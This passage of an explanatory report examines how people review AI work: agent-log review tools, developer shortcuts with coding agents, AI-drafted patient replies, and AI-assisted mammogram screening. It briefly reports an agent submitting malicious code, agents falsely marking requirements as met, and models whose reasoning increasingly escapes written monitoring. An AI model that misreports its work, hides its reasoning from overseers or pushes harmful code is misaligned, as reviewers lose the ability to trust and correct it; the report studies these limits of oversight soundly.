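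This may also be why the Flowchart did worst on wrong answers. It drew attention to the order of the steps, which was usually fine, and away from the details inside them. The Specification could also mislead reviewers, because it showed a tick for any requirement the agent had recorded as met, even wrongly. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these green ticks contributed to the false confidence in the third study. Software that writes summaries from an agent's log could easily repeat the agent's errors in the same way.

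People also tended to check what was easy to check. In the third study, most went over calculations or compared screenshots with the text, and sometimes missed an error elsewhere in the job. Automation bias probably contributed, but even a reviewer who distrusts the agent can spend four minutes checking the wrong details.

### Seeing the steps as a graph

A later experiment had better results. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Trace2Flow, a tool that turns an agent's log into a graph of steps. The reviewer can click on a step to see its inputs and outputs, and can rerun it.

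Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed finished office tasks, some with the graph and some without. Either way, they saw a description of the job, the instructions to the agent, a checklist of its progress and the final output. They recalled 94% of the agent's main steps with the graph and 78% without it. They reached the correct verdict in 15 of 23 reviews with the graph and 7 of 23 without.

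The odds of a correct verdict were about 14 times higher with the graph, after adjustment for the task and the person. The plausible range is about 2 to 100 times, so the graph seems to have helped, but how much is unclear.

The benefit depended on the error:

| Task | What went wrong | Correct verdicts without graph | Correct verdicts with graph |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Screening CVs | The agent accepted a fictional place as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
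| Sorting news articles | The instructions sent both groups of articles to the wrong place | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Listing books | The instructions left out a separate sheet for non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Adding customer reviews | The agent added old reviews along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

In the news and book tasks, the error changed the shape of the graph. One participant saw branches leading to the first and second sheets and realised there should have been a third. A list of completed actions can't easily show a missing step like this. In the customer review task, the agent had read the old reviews but never used them to filter the new ones. The only sign of this was a missing connection between two steps, and most people overlooked it. In the CV task, the graph could show that the agent had checked the candidate's location, but not that the location was made up.

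People did best when they compared one source with another, such as the instructions with the output. They were right in 17 of 23 of these reviews, but in only 1 of 10 when they just looked at the output. One person who wrongly approved the CV screening had seen three CVs in the folder, three rows in the spreadsheet and one candidate marked as a fit, and assumed it had worked. Participants chose how to check, so more careful people may have done more comparing. Even so, reviewers can catch an error like the misdirected news articles only by comparing the output with what the job required, because the output looks fine on its own.

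These results don't necessarily conflict with the poor performance of Microsoft's Flowchart. Trace2Flow let people see the data passing between steps, and two of the four errors in its test were of a kind that graphs show well. The test also compared Trace2Flow with a plain checklist that had no detailed log or list of assumptions.

The experiment's biggest weakness is that every task contained an error, so it couldn't measure false alarms. If the graph merely made people more suspicious, it would have raised their scores here but caused more false alarms in ordinary work. Wu, Wang and colleagues also timed a follow-up task but not the reviews, so it is unknown how much extra review time, if any, the higher catch rate required.

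### The shortcuts developers take

Outside a study, reviewers don't have to look at the record. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, nearly all of them several times a week. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They talked most about reviewing the code afterwards and had found ways to avoid reading all of it.

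Some developers treated the agent's plan, which they had often spent a lot of time on, as a reliable account of what it had done. Checking a plan is much quicker than checking code, but developers can't tell from the plan whether the agent followed it. A reasonable process has the same weakness, but developers may be even more inclined to believe a plan because they helped write it.

Others relied on tests, which are small programs that check whether the code does what it should. One developer argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code. Tests can catch errors that a tired reader would miss, and rerunning them takes almost no effort. But an agent often writes the tests as well. If it has misunderstood the requirement, it may build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests, and the code will pass. The developer accepted this, and said that people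 must review the tests and take full responsibility for them.

A third shortcut was to skim the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes for anything odd. Skimming can catch an unnecessary function or a missing file, but it would probably miss a price the agent had estimated, because that price looks like any other.

The fourth was to trust the agent with unfamiliar work. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had read every line and reported that "they looked legit". He could follow the record but didn't know enough to judge it. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Their agreement is weaker evidence if both learned the same mistake from similar data.

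Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and there is a good case for that. Developers find code they didn't write harder to understand. When an agent fixes one problem, it may also change something elsewhere, so they have to review all the code again. A shortcut may be enough checking for a quick prototype. Some developers were far stricter when the code had to fit into a larger system, and one read and approved every line.

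The interviews describe habits but don't count errors, so they can't show which shortcut misses the most errors. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to check the result instead of watching the agent work. Agents now do longer jobs, which leave more to review at the end and give reviewers more reason to take shortcuts.

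Careful review can still prevent serious harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a 2026 case in which a human maintainer of a public software project refused an agent's malicious code.

### Reasoning that never reaches the record

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, but a reviewer looking for the cause of an error has never been able to rely on this text fully. One developer in the interviews estimated that his agent's explanations of its own actions were wrong 10% of the time, though they still sounded confident.

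The record may also become less informative. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell, from the available evidence, what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on the same tests.

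One of these properties is the need to write down working to solve a hard problem. Without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for earlier models was about six minutes, and OpenAI expects the trend to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better basic training improves a model's ability to reason without writing, and concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect, and neither source shows how many more errors a human reviewer would miss.

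Losing the model's written reasoning matters little for some errors. A reviewer checking the youth ticket price needs the web page it came from, and the agent's software can record every page the agent opens, whatever the model writes. The reasoning matters more when a step depends on the model's judgement, such as whether a candidate suits a job. If the model gives no reasons, the log will contain only the CV and the verdict, and the reviewer will have to read the CV and assess the candidate again.

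## Doctors editing AI-drafted replies to patients

To know whether an AI-drafted reply is right, a doctor has to assess the patient's question again, much as a recruiter who gets only a CV and a verdict has to reassess the candidate. Many clinics let patients write to their doctor through a portal, a secure website linked to their medical record. An AI model drafts a reply from the patient's message, often with details from the record. The doctor can edit and send the draft or write a new reply. This is approval before action, because nothing reaches the patient until the doctor sends it. The doctor remains responsible for the advice.

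Clinics want help answering patients' messages because the volume has grown. Patients wrote 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020, according to *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026). Tim Burdick, a family doctor at Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New England, sees around 15 patients a day and then answers messages in the evening. He can get roughly 500 messages a week, according to NEPM's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026).

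### Twenty doctors and four planted errors

In 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues published a simulation in *npj Digital Medicine* that tested how well doctors check these drafts. They recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each doctor edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages before "sending" them.

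Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four drafts that contained errors. One misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that each error got past 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors. The average doctor failed to correct about two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. The researchers judged the replies that doctors sent, so the success rate of about one third measures noticing and fixing errors together.

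Seven to nine of the 20 doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. For each draft, at least four others edited the text but left the error in. A hospital that took edits as proof of careful review would have counted those reviews as careful.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the doctors called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted them and 75% (15 doctors) thought them safe to use. Only one doctor had sent no errors, so at least 14 of those 15 had just sent a faulty reply. Their confidence is understandable, since most of the drafts they saw were good and they had no way of knowing how many errors they had missed.

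### A child's diabetes answered as a stomach bug

In diabetic ketoacidosis, the body has too little insulin to use sugar, so it burns fat instead, and acids build up in the blood. The condition can kill a child within days and is sometimes the first sign of diabetes. Like a virus, it can cause vomiting and stomach pain, but it also tends to cause great thirst and frequent urination.

According to Medical Economics, the message described textbook signs of the condition, but the draft gave general information about stomach viruses. Only five of the 20 doctors flagged the omission. With so few doctors, the true share who would flag it could plausibly be from about 11% to 47%.

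To catch the error, the doctor had to go back to the parent's message and make the diagnosis. That meant seeing that the symptoms suggested something other than a stomach virus and that the child needed urgent care. Checking each sentence about stomach viruses would not have revealed the error, because none of them was false. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, makes the similar point that omissions are hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent.

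The same review cites a case in which human checking worked well, reducing clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The errors were common, which should have kept reviewers alert. Doctors also know what a note they dictated should contain, but they may not have decided what to tell a patient when they open a drafted reply.

However, hidden omissions can't explain all the misses, because at least 13 doctors also let through the misspelt medicine. Biro and colleagues suggest automation bias and heavy workloads, among other causes. They also suspect that the good drafts made the doctors less vigilant.

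### From the simulation to the clinic

The doctors knew that the patients were fictitious and that a careless reply couldn't hurt anyone, so they may have been less careful than they would be in practice. Doctors may also know more about their own patients, for example that a child has lost weight or that a patient had a clot last year.

On the other hand, errors were unusually common, appearing in four of the 18 drafts (22%). In an earlier study from Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system, 7% of replies drafted by OpenAI's GPT-4 were unsafe if left unedited, and 58% could be sent as they were. The two studies defined errors differently, and newer models probably make fewer errors. But laboratory studies of people searching for rare targets suggest that doctors would miss a larger share of errors if fewer drafts contained one. Doctors' inboxes also hold far more than 18 messages,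 and doctors often answer them at the end of a long day.

If 7% of drafts were unsafe and doctors repaired a third of those, nearly 5% of the replies they sent from drafts would still be unsafe. This estimate combines results from two small studies of different drafts, and it assumes doctors use good and bad drafts equally often. In live use they discard most drafts, and they may discard the worst ones.

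The simulation also had no group of doctors who wrote their own replies. Some doctors might have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug even without an AI draft. The study shows that doctors often miss errors in drafts, but it can't show whether the drafts made their replies worse.

### How much of a draft survives

Dartmouth's announcement *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) warned that correcting an AI-drafted message may take longer than writing one from scratch. It described an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinicians, but the underlying paper measured something narrower.

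Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, trained models on about 144,000 of those conversations and evaluated drafts on three sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages. The hospital didn't allow the models to answer live messages, so no doctor edited the drafts during real work. An AI judge compared each draft with a clinician's reply to the same message. It looked for each sentence of the reply in the draft, and counted what the clinician would have to add and delete. The judge agreed with human experts 96% of the time.

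The comparison gives two numbers. Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains, and precision is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep. The paper combines them in a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best commercial model in the test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra guidance, had a precision of 20% and a recall of 43%. For a five-sentence reply, this is roughly equivalent to a ten-sentence draft with two useful sentences, leaving the doctor to delete eight and write three. Without guidance, three small models that a hospital could run itself did worse, averaging 7% precision and 26% recall on 300 real messages with carefully written expert replies.

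The drafts also differed from clinicians' replies in kind. This table shows how often each type of content appeared, with the small models again working without extra guidance:

| Content of the reply | Clinicians | Small AI models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Question about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Question about medication | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% |

Clinicians often asked the patient for more information when the models gave an answer. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medicine might require a change in diet, while a physician asked whether she might be pregnant. The doctor needed more information before giving any advice, so better wording wouldn't have fixed the draft.

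Seegmiller and colleagues estimate that drafts from the best models would reduce a clinician's edits by 25% to 26%, compared with writing the whole reply. A draft written by another clinician would reduce them by 24%. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a draft is wrong, because two competent clinicians can answer the same patient differently and the method counts every difference as work.

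That probably exaggerates the editing, since a busy doctor may keep an acceptable sentence they wouldn't have written. The score also weights deletions and additions equally, although deleting a paragraph takes less time and thought than writing one. But it leaves out the time spent reading the draft and checking its facts against the record, which could outweigh both.

The study didn't measure how long doctors took, so the claim that editing may take longer than writing is an inference. Burdick, who co-wrote the paper, guessed in comments to Dartmouth that doctors may spend more time editing a draft than writing a new reply if they have to change 75% of it, and that the benefit becomes substantial only when they change less than 30%. Physicians he works with say that drafts save them about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. Dartmouth left measuring editing time to future work.

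Training the small models on examples built around what clinicians include in their replies improved them, and the best nearly matched Gemini. The commercial models date from 2025, and a later one might do better. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. On a five-point scale of quality, drafts from Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, scored 2.95. Drafts from systems that the hospital had built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected the hospital's drafts to take less effort to edit, but Cao and colleagues didn't measure editing time either.

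*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a small randomised trial on hospital paperwork, not replies to patients. In the trial, 17 doctors at Kyoto University Hospital either edited AI drafts or wrote from scratch. Discharge summaries took 59 seconds less with a draft, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 151 seconds less to 32 seconds more. Referral letters took longer with a draft. Drafts may therefore save useful time on some documents and add time on others.

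In a study by Poursoltan and colleagues, described in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026), edits to clinical interpretations took the most time per message, but scheduling edits took the most time in total because doctors made them so often. A clinic might therefore save more time by giving the drafting system a correct calendar than by improving its medical reasoning, though a calendar would not help in cases like that of the child with diabetes.

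Some systems let doctors tell the AI what to change instead of rewriting the text themselves. In *Editing with AI*, nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing a draft directly or giving the AI instructions. Giving instructions reduced their effort but introduced errors. Direct editing was more precise but took more work.

### Drafts in working clinics

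The first trials in clinics found that drafts made work feel easier but no faster. UC San Diego's *Study Reveals AI Enhances Physician-Patient Communication* (2024) reports this result from what the university called the first randomised prospective evaluation, and says the drafts eased doctors' mental burden by giving them a sympathetic reply to start from.

Patricia Garcia and colleagues studied 162 clinicians in primary care and gastroenterology, as Physician's Weekly reported. The clinicians used 20% of the AI drafts on average, and the time they spent reading, writing and acting on messages didn't change. Among the 73 who completed surveys before and after, the average score for task load fell from 61.31 to 47.26, and work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62. More than half of the clinicians didn't complete both surveys, and those who liked the tool may have been more likely to respond.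 Still, doctors benefit if their work is less tiring, even if it takes just as long.

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* surveyed healthcare professionals about using generative AI for clinical documents. Users thought it saved them about 26 minutes a day, but their documentation burden didn't differ significantly from that of similar people who didn't use it.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a New York study of 75 healthcare professionals from October 2023 to August 2024, found that starting from a draft saved a little time per reply. These replies took a median of 331 seconds, against 355 for those written from scratch, according to NYU Stern. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. Better instructions to the model raised use from 12% to 20%.

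That saves 24 seconds on about one draft in five. If clinicians spent six seconds looking at each draft they rejected, they would save no time overall. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, some of which needed no reply. Clinicians also chose when to use a draft, so they may have used drafts for easier questions, which could explain part of the 24-second saving.

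Doctors discard four drafts in five, while users of coding agents approve 97% of commands. Refusing a command may hold up a developer's work, but a doctor who ignores a draft can simply answer the patient without it. The drafts therefore influence fewer replies than their number suggests. The discard rate doesn't measure how many errors doctors catch, however, since a doctor may reject a correct draft for being too long.

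The largest account of live use is *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, October 2026), which summarises a study of 983,154 first replies by 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University Irving Medical Center from March 2023 to May 2025. The hospital introduced Epic's drafting tool in December 2024. Adoption of the tool was associated with an 8.6% longer wait for a reply, but the wait was 29.5% shorter when clinicians used a draft.

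These figures measure how long patients waited, not how long doctors worked. A doctor can answer within the hour and still spend five minutes on the reply. Doctors may also have used drafts mainly for simple questions, which they would have answered quickly anyway. The study was observational, so something else that changed at the hospital could have lengthened the overall wait.

The share of replies sent after hours changed by only 0.61 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, also reports no drop in after-hours work. But the average combines two opposite patterns. For questions about test results that arrived during the day, using a draft was associated with a share of after-hours replies 3.67 percentage points lower. For messages that arrived outside working hours, it was associated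 with a share 4.52 points higher. Yesil attributes the increase to ready drafts making it easier to answer from home. Patients may welcome that, but it moves work into the doctor's evening.

### A flawed draft against a hurried doctor

Doctors make mistakes in their own replies, and some patients wait days for an answer. A draft could therefore improve care even if the doctor misses most of its errors. The AI may include a warning that a tired doctor would leave out, or explain a test result that the doctor would have mentioned only briefly.

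*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review, describes a study of 195 questions from a public online forum. Healthcare professionals preferred a chatbot's answer to a doctor's in 78.6% of evaluations, and rated the chatbot's answers empathetic far more often. However, the doctors on the forum didn't have full medical histories, and the chatbot's answers were much longer. In a smaller test by Kaur and colleagues, GPT replies scored higher than doctors' for empathy and readability, with no significant difference in accuracy. That test used ten replies from each (*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*), too few to detect a modest difference in dangerous errors.

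Kindness and speed are valuable in a reply, but they can make a wrong answer more harmful. A parent who would have taken a sick child to hospital if nobody had replied may stay at home after a prompt, sympathetic message that wrongly suggests a stomach virus. For a question about the clinic's opening hours, a quick reply with a small mistake may be better than a perfect one days later. An average over all messages would hide this difference.

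A fair test would assign real messages at random to doctors who write their own replies and doctors who edit drafts. Specialists who didn't know how each reply was written would look for harmful errors, including omissions. They would also judge the unedited drafts, which the clinic would not send. The Kyoto trial compared these three kinds of document. A trial of messages would also need to record how long the patient waited, what happened to the patient, and the doctor's total time, including time spent on discarded drafts.

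Such a trial would have to be far larger than the simulation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful errors from 5% to 3%, it would need about 1,500 replies in each group if the replies were independent, and more in practice because replies by the same doctor tend to be similar. A hospital the size of Columbia's handles enough messages to run one. Clinics would have good reason to use edited drafts if these contained fewer harmful errors than doctors' own replies, even though doctors overlook many of the AI's mistakes. But if edited drafts contained as many harmful errors as unedited ones, the doctors' review would take time and do little to make replies safer.

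## Mammogram screening with AI and fewer human readings

AI-assisted breast screening has been tested in a large randomised trial of the kind still needed for AI-drafted replies to patients. In the Swedish trial, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than radiologists who read every scan in pairs, and they did a little over half as many readings.

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Screening programmes offer one at regular intervals to women without symptoms, and radiologists recall the few with suspicious scans for more tests. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read every scan. In Germany they read independently, and a meeting of specialists may settle difficult cases, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The work involves hundreds of images a week, most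 with no sign of cancer, and screening programmes are short of radiologists.

Double reading still misses cancers. Some appear later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal mammogram and the next scheduled one. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the earlier scan.

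### One reader or two

The Swedish trial, MASAI, ran at four sites in the southwest of the country. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a system called Transpara scored each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10 and marked any suspicious areas on the image. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. Radiologists decided which women to recall.

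*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers from the next two years.

| | Screening with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
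| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives (recalls without cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened and took 44% fewer readings. Radiologists recalled 83 more women in the AI group than in the double-reading group, but 76 more of those recalled had cancer, so there were only seven more false positives. Double reading took about 419 readings for each cancer found, compared with 181 with AI. If each reading takes one minute, AI saved radiologists about 800 hours. A hospital would have to weigh the price of the software against that saving.

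The interval cancer results are reassuring, but some of the coverage overstated them. ecancer reported that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%. There were 82 cases with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be chance, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial aimed only to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and it narrowly succeeded. A programme that wants to cut its readings by almost half mainly needs to know that it won't miss more cancers as a result.

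Sensitivity, the share of these cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared over the next two years. Chance may explain some of the 65 extra diagnoses. The rest are probably cancers that would have stayed hidden for more than two years, and finding those raises sensitivity without preventing any interval cancers.

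Finding such a cancer early helps if it would have become dangerous, but leads to unnecessary treatment if it would never have caused harm. The types of cancer found give some reason for optimism, since 53 of the extra 76 were invasive, and these were mainly small and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. But the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis.

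The trial also covered only one country, one AI system and radiologists with moderate to high experience. Its results don't show whether women would be as willing to attend screening if they knew that only one person would read most scans.

### Sending the second reader where the risk is

The score lets a programme assign its second reader to the scans where a second reading is most likely to help. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that, in Norwegian screening data, an older version of a scoring system gave its top score to 87% of the cancers detected at screening. In MASAI's AI group, radiologists made 8,205 more readings than there were women, so at most about 15% of the scans had a second reading. If those scans contained 87% of the cancers found, at least one in 28 of them showed a cancer, compared with about one in 1,000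 of the rest.

People are better at finding targets when they are common, so sorting scans by risk may improve the reading of high-risk scans as well as save time on the others. It should make the reading of low-risk scans worse, because the single radiologist who reads them now encounters cancer even more rarely than before.

The score is worse at identifying the cancers that people miss. Only 45% of the interval cancers in the Norwegian data had received the top score, so MASAI's rule would have sent more than half of them to a single reader. A newer version of the system gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening but did no better on interval cancers. Still, radiologists had also missed the interval cancers with the top score, and a mark on the right part of the image would give them a better chance of seeing some of those.

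The AI group in MASAI had both the sorting and the marks, so the trial can't separate their effects. The sorting explains most of the drop in readings. The marks probably explain much of the increase in cancers found, since taking a reader away from most scans wouldn't be expected to find more.

The narrowness of the task also matters. The AI points to an area of an image that the radiologist already has, so the radiologist can check the suggestion with a quick look. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI helps more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, where checking an answer takes much the same reasoning as producing one. The review describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without, although the model scored 92% alone. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the trial didn't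 test Sánchez's explanation, but it shows that doctors can have a better answer available and fail to benefit from it.

Breast screening also has an unusually good way to discover its mistakes. A missed cancer is often diagnosed before the next screening, as an interval cancer, and a programme that follows women for two years can count these cancers to compare ways of reading mammograms. By contrast, a shop may never learn that its agent refunded the wrong order if the customer doesn't complain.

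### What agents can borrow from MASAI

Transpara is a scoring tool, not an AI agent. It doesn't recall women, book tests or write to patients, and a mistake in its score can't set off a chain of further actions. MASAI therefore doesn't show that one person can safely supervise an agent that does these things.

But the method of assigning reviewers could carry over. The shop from the refund example could train a model on past refunds whose outcomes it knows, then assign two reviewers to the riskiest new refunds and one to the rest. Unlike escalation, this method has a person check even the low-risk cases. In MASAI, a radiologist therefore still had some chance of finding a cancer that the AI had rated low-risk.

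The shop would also need good evidence that the score works. Developers trained and tested the AI in MASAI on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. An agent's 95% confidence in a refund isn't comparable evidence unless someone has checked how often the agent is right at that level of confidence. Reviewers would need to see the original complaint and order, as radiologists see the image, and not just the agent's account of them.

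Delays in discovering errors are a bigger problem with agents than with mammograms. A hospital can use two years of follow-up to decide whether to change how it reads mammograms, but an agent's software may change many times in that period. A business would have to check a random sample of low-risk cases promptly and thoroughly to find the errors its score missed. For irreversible actions, it would have to do this in a test environment or on past cases before relying on the score.

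### Radiologists with a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the AI is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with what appeared to be a new AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

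| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the system's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists, who had over 15 years of experience on average according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones but still got more than half of the scans wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow the system when it suggested too high a category.

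Experience may protect better against some errors than others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 such scans unremarkable without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. Experts may find a false mark easier to dismiss than a wrong category for the whole scan, though with three readers at each level the difference could also be chance.

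An AI can also mislead readers when it fails to mark a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten readers from Britain's National Health Service, who examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. This is the most worrying result for MASAI's low-risk scans, because only one reader examines them and may be less likely to see a cancer that the AI hasn't marked.

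### How both results can hold

Dratsch and colleagues measured the harm done by wrong suggestions, while MASAI measured the combined effect of right and wrong suggestions on real screening. An AI that badly misleads radiologists when it is wrong can still improve their work overall if its errors are rare enough.

Let u be a radiologist's accuracy without AI, a the accuracy with a correct suggestion, b the accuracy with a wrong one, and w the share of suggestions that are wrong. The AI improves accuracy if:

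(1 − w)·a + w·b > u, or w < (a − u) ÷ (a − b)

The Dratsch experiment had no readings without suggestions, so the radiologists' accuracy without AI, u, is unknown. If it was 75% for everyone, the AI would help very experienced radiologists when fewer than about 20% of its suggestions were wrong, and inexperienced ones when fewer than about 8% were. In the test set 30% were wrong, so on that assumption both groups did worse than they would have alone. The experiment can't show how many errors automation bias causes in a real clinic, because a system in ordinary use would be wrong much less often and the radiologists knew that no patient would suffer if they followed bad advice.

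However, MASAI doesn't show that radiologists resist the AI's mistakes. Some women in the AI group may have had cancers that two unaided radiologists would have caught. The trial shows only that any such missed cancers were fewer than the extra cancers found with AI, at least among those found at screening. The formula suggests that a hospital with many inexperienced readers should be more cautious, because the same AI errors would do more harm there.

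The form of the suggestion probably mattered too. Dratsch's system answered the same question the radiologist had to decide. In MASAI, marks showed the radiologist where to look, but the radiologist still had to decide whether to recall the patient. Agents are usually more like Dratsch's system, because they present a finished refund or code change.

RSNA reports several possible safeguards, such as showing how confident the system is, explaining how it reasons, and making users feel accountable for their own decisions. Teaching people about AI may not be enough. In another trial that Sánchez describes, all 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, but those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it doesn't show whether the training reduced the harm.

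A hospital can also hide the AI's results until the radiologists have given theirs. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study that kept both human readers and added the AI as an independent third. The radiologists couldn't see the AI's results, but a high enough AI score sent a scan to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This was better than conventional double reading. It keeps the AI from influencing the radiologists' readings, but two radiologists still have to read every scan, so a hospital that is short of radiologists may still prefer MASAI's approach.

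### Unaided detection after AI arrives

A reviewer who relies on AI for months may become worse at working without it. MASAI can't show whether this happened, because it didn't measure how well radiologists worked alone after using AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor works.

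Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 but still performed some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

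The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall. But the study was observational. Doctors weren't randomly assigned to work with or without AI for three months, and the patients differed between the two periods. The later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and that makes the fall harder to explain. Even after adjustment for the differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were lower after the AI arrived.

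Other explanations are possible. Zhou points out that it isn't clear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to an unaided examination. If doctors tended to use the AI on patients who seemed more likely to have growths, there would have been fewer growths to find in the unaided group. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they may have looked for less time.

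If AI caused the fall, the doctors may have searched less actively after getting used to a system that pointed things out, rather than lost skill. They had an average of 28 years' experience and were still doing unaided examinations, so it would be surprising if they had forgotten how to recognise an adenoma within three months. A clinic could perhaps reverse less active searching more easily than lost knowledge.

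Two other studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
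| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
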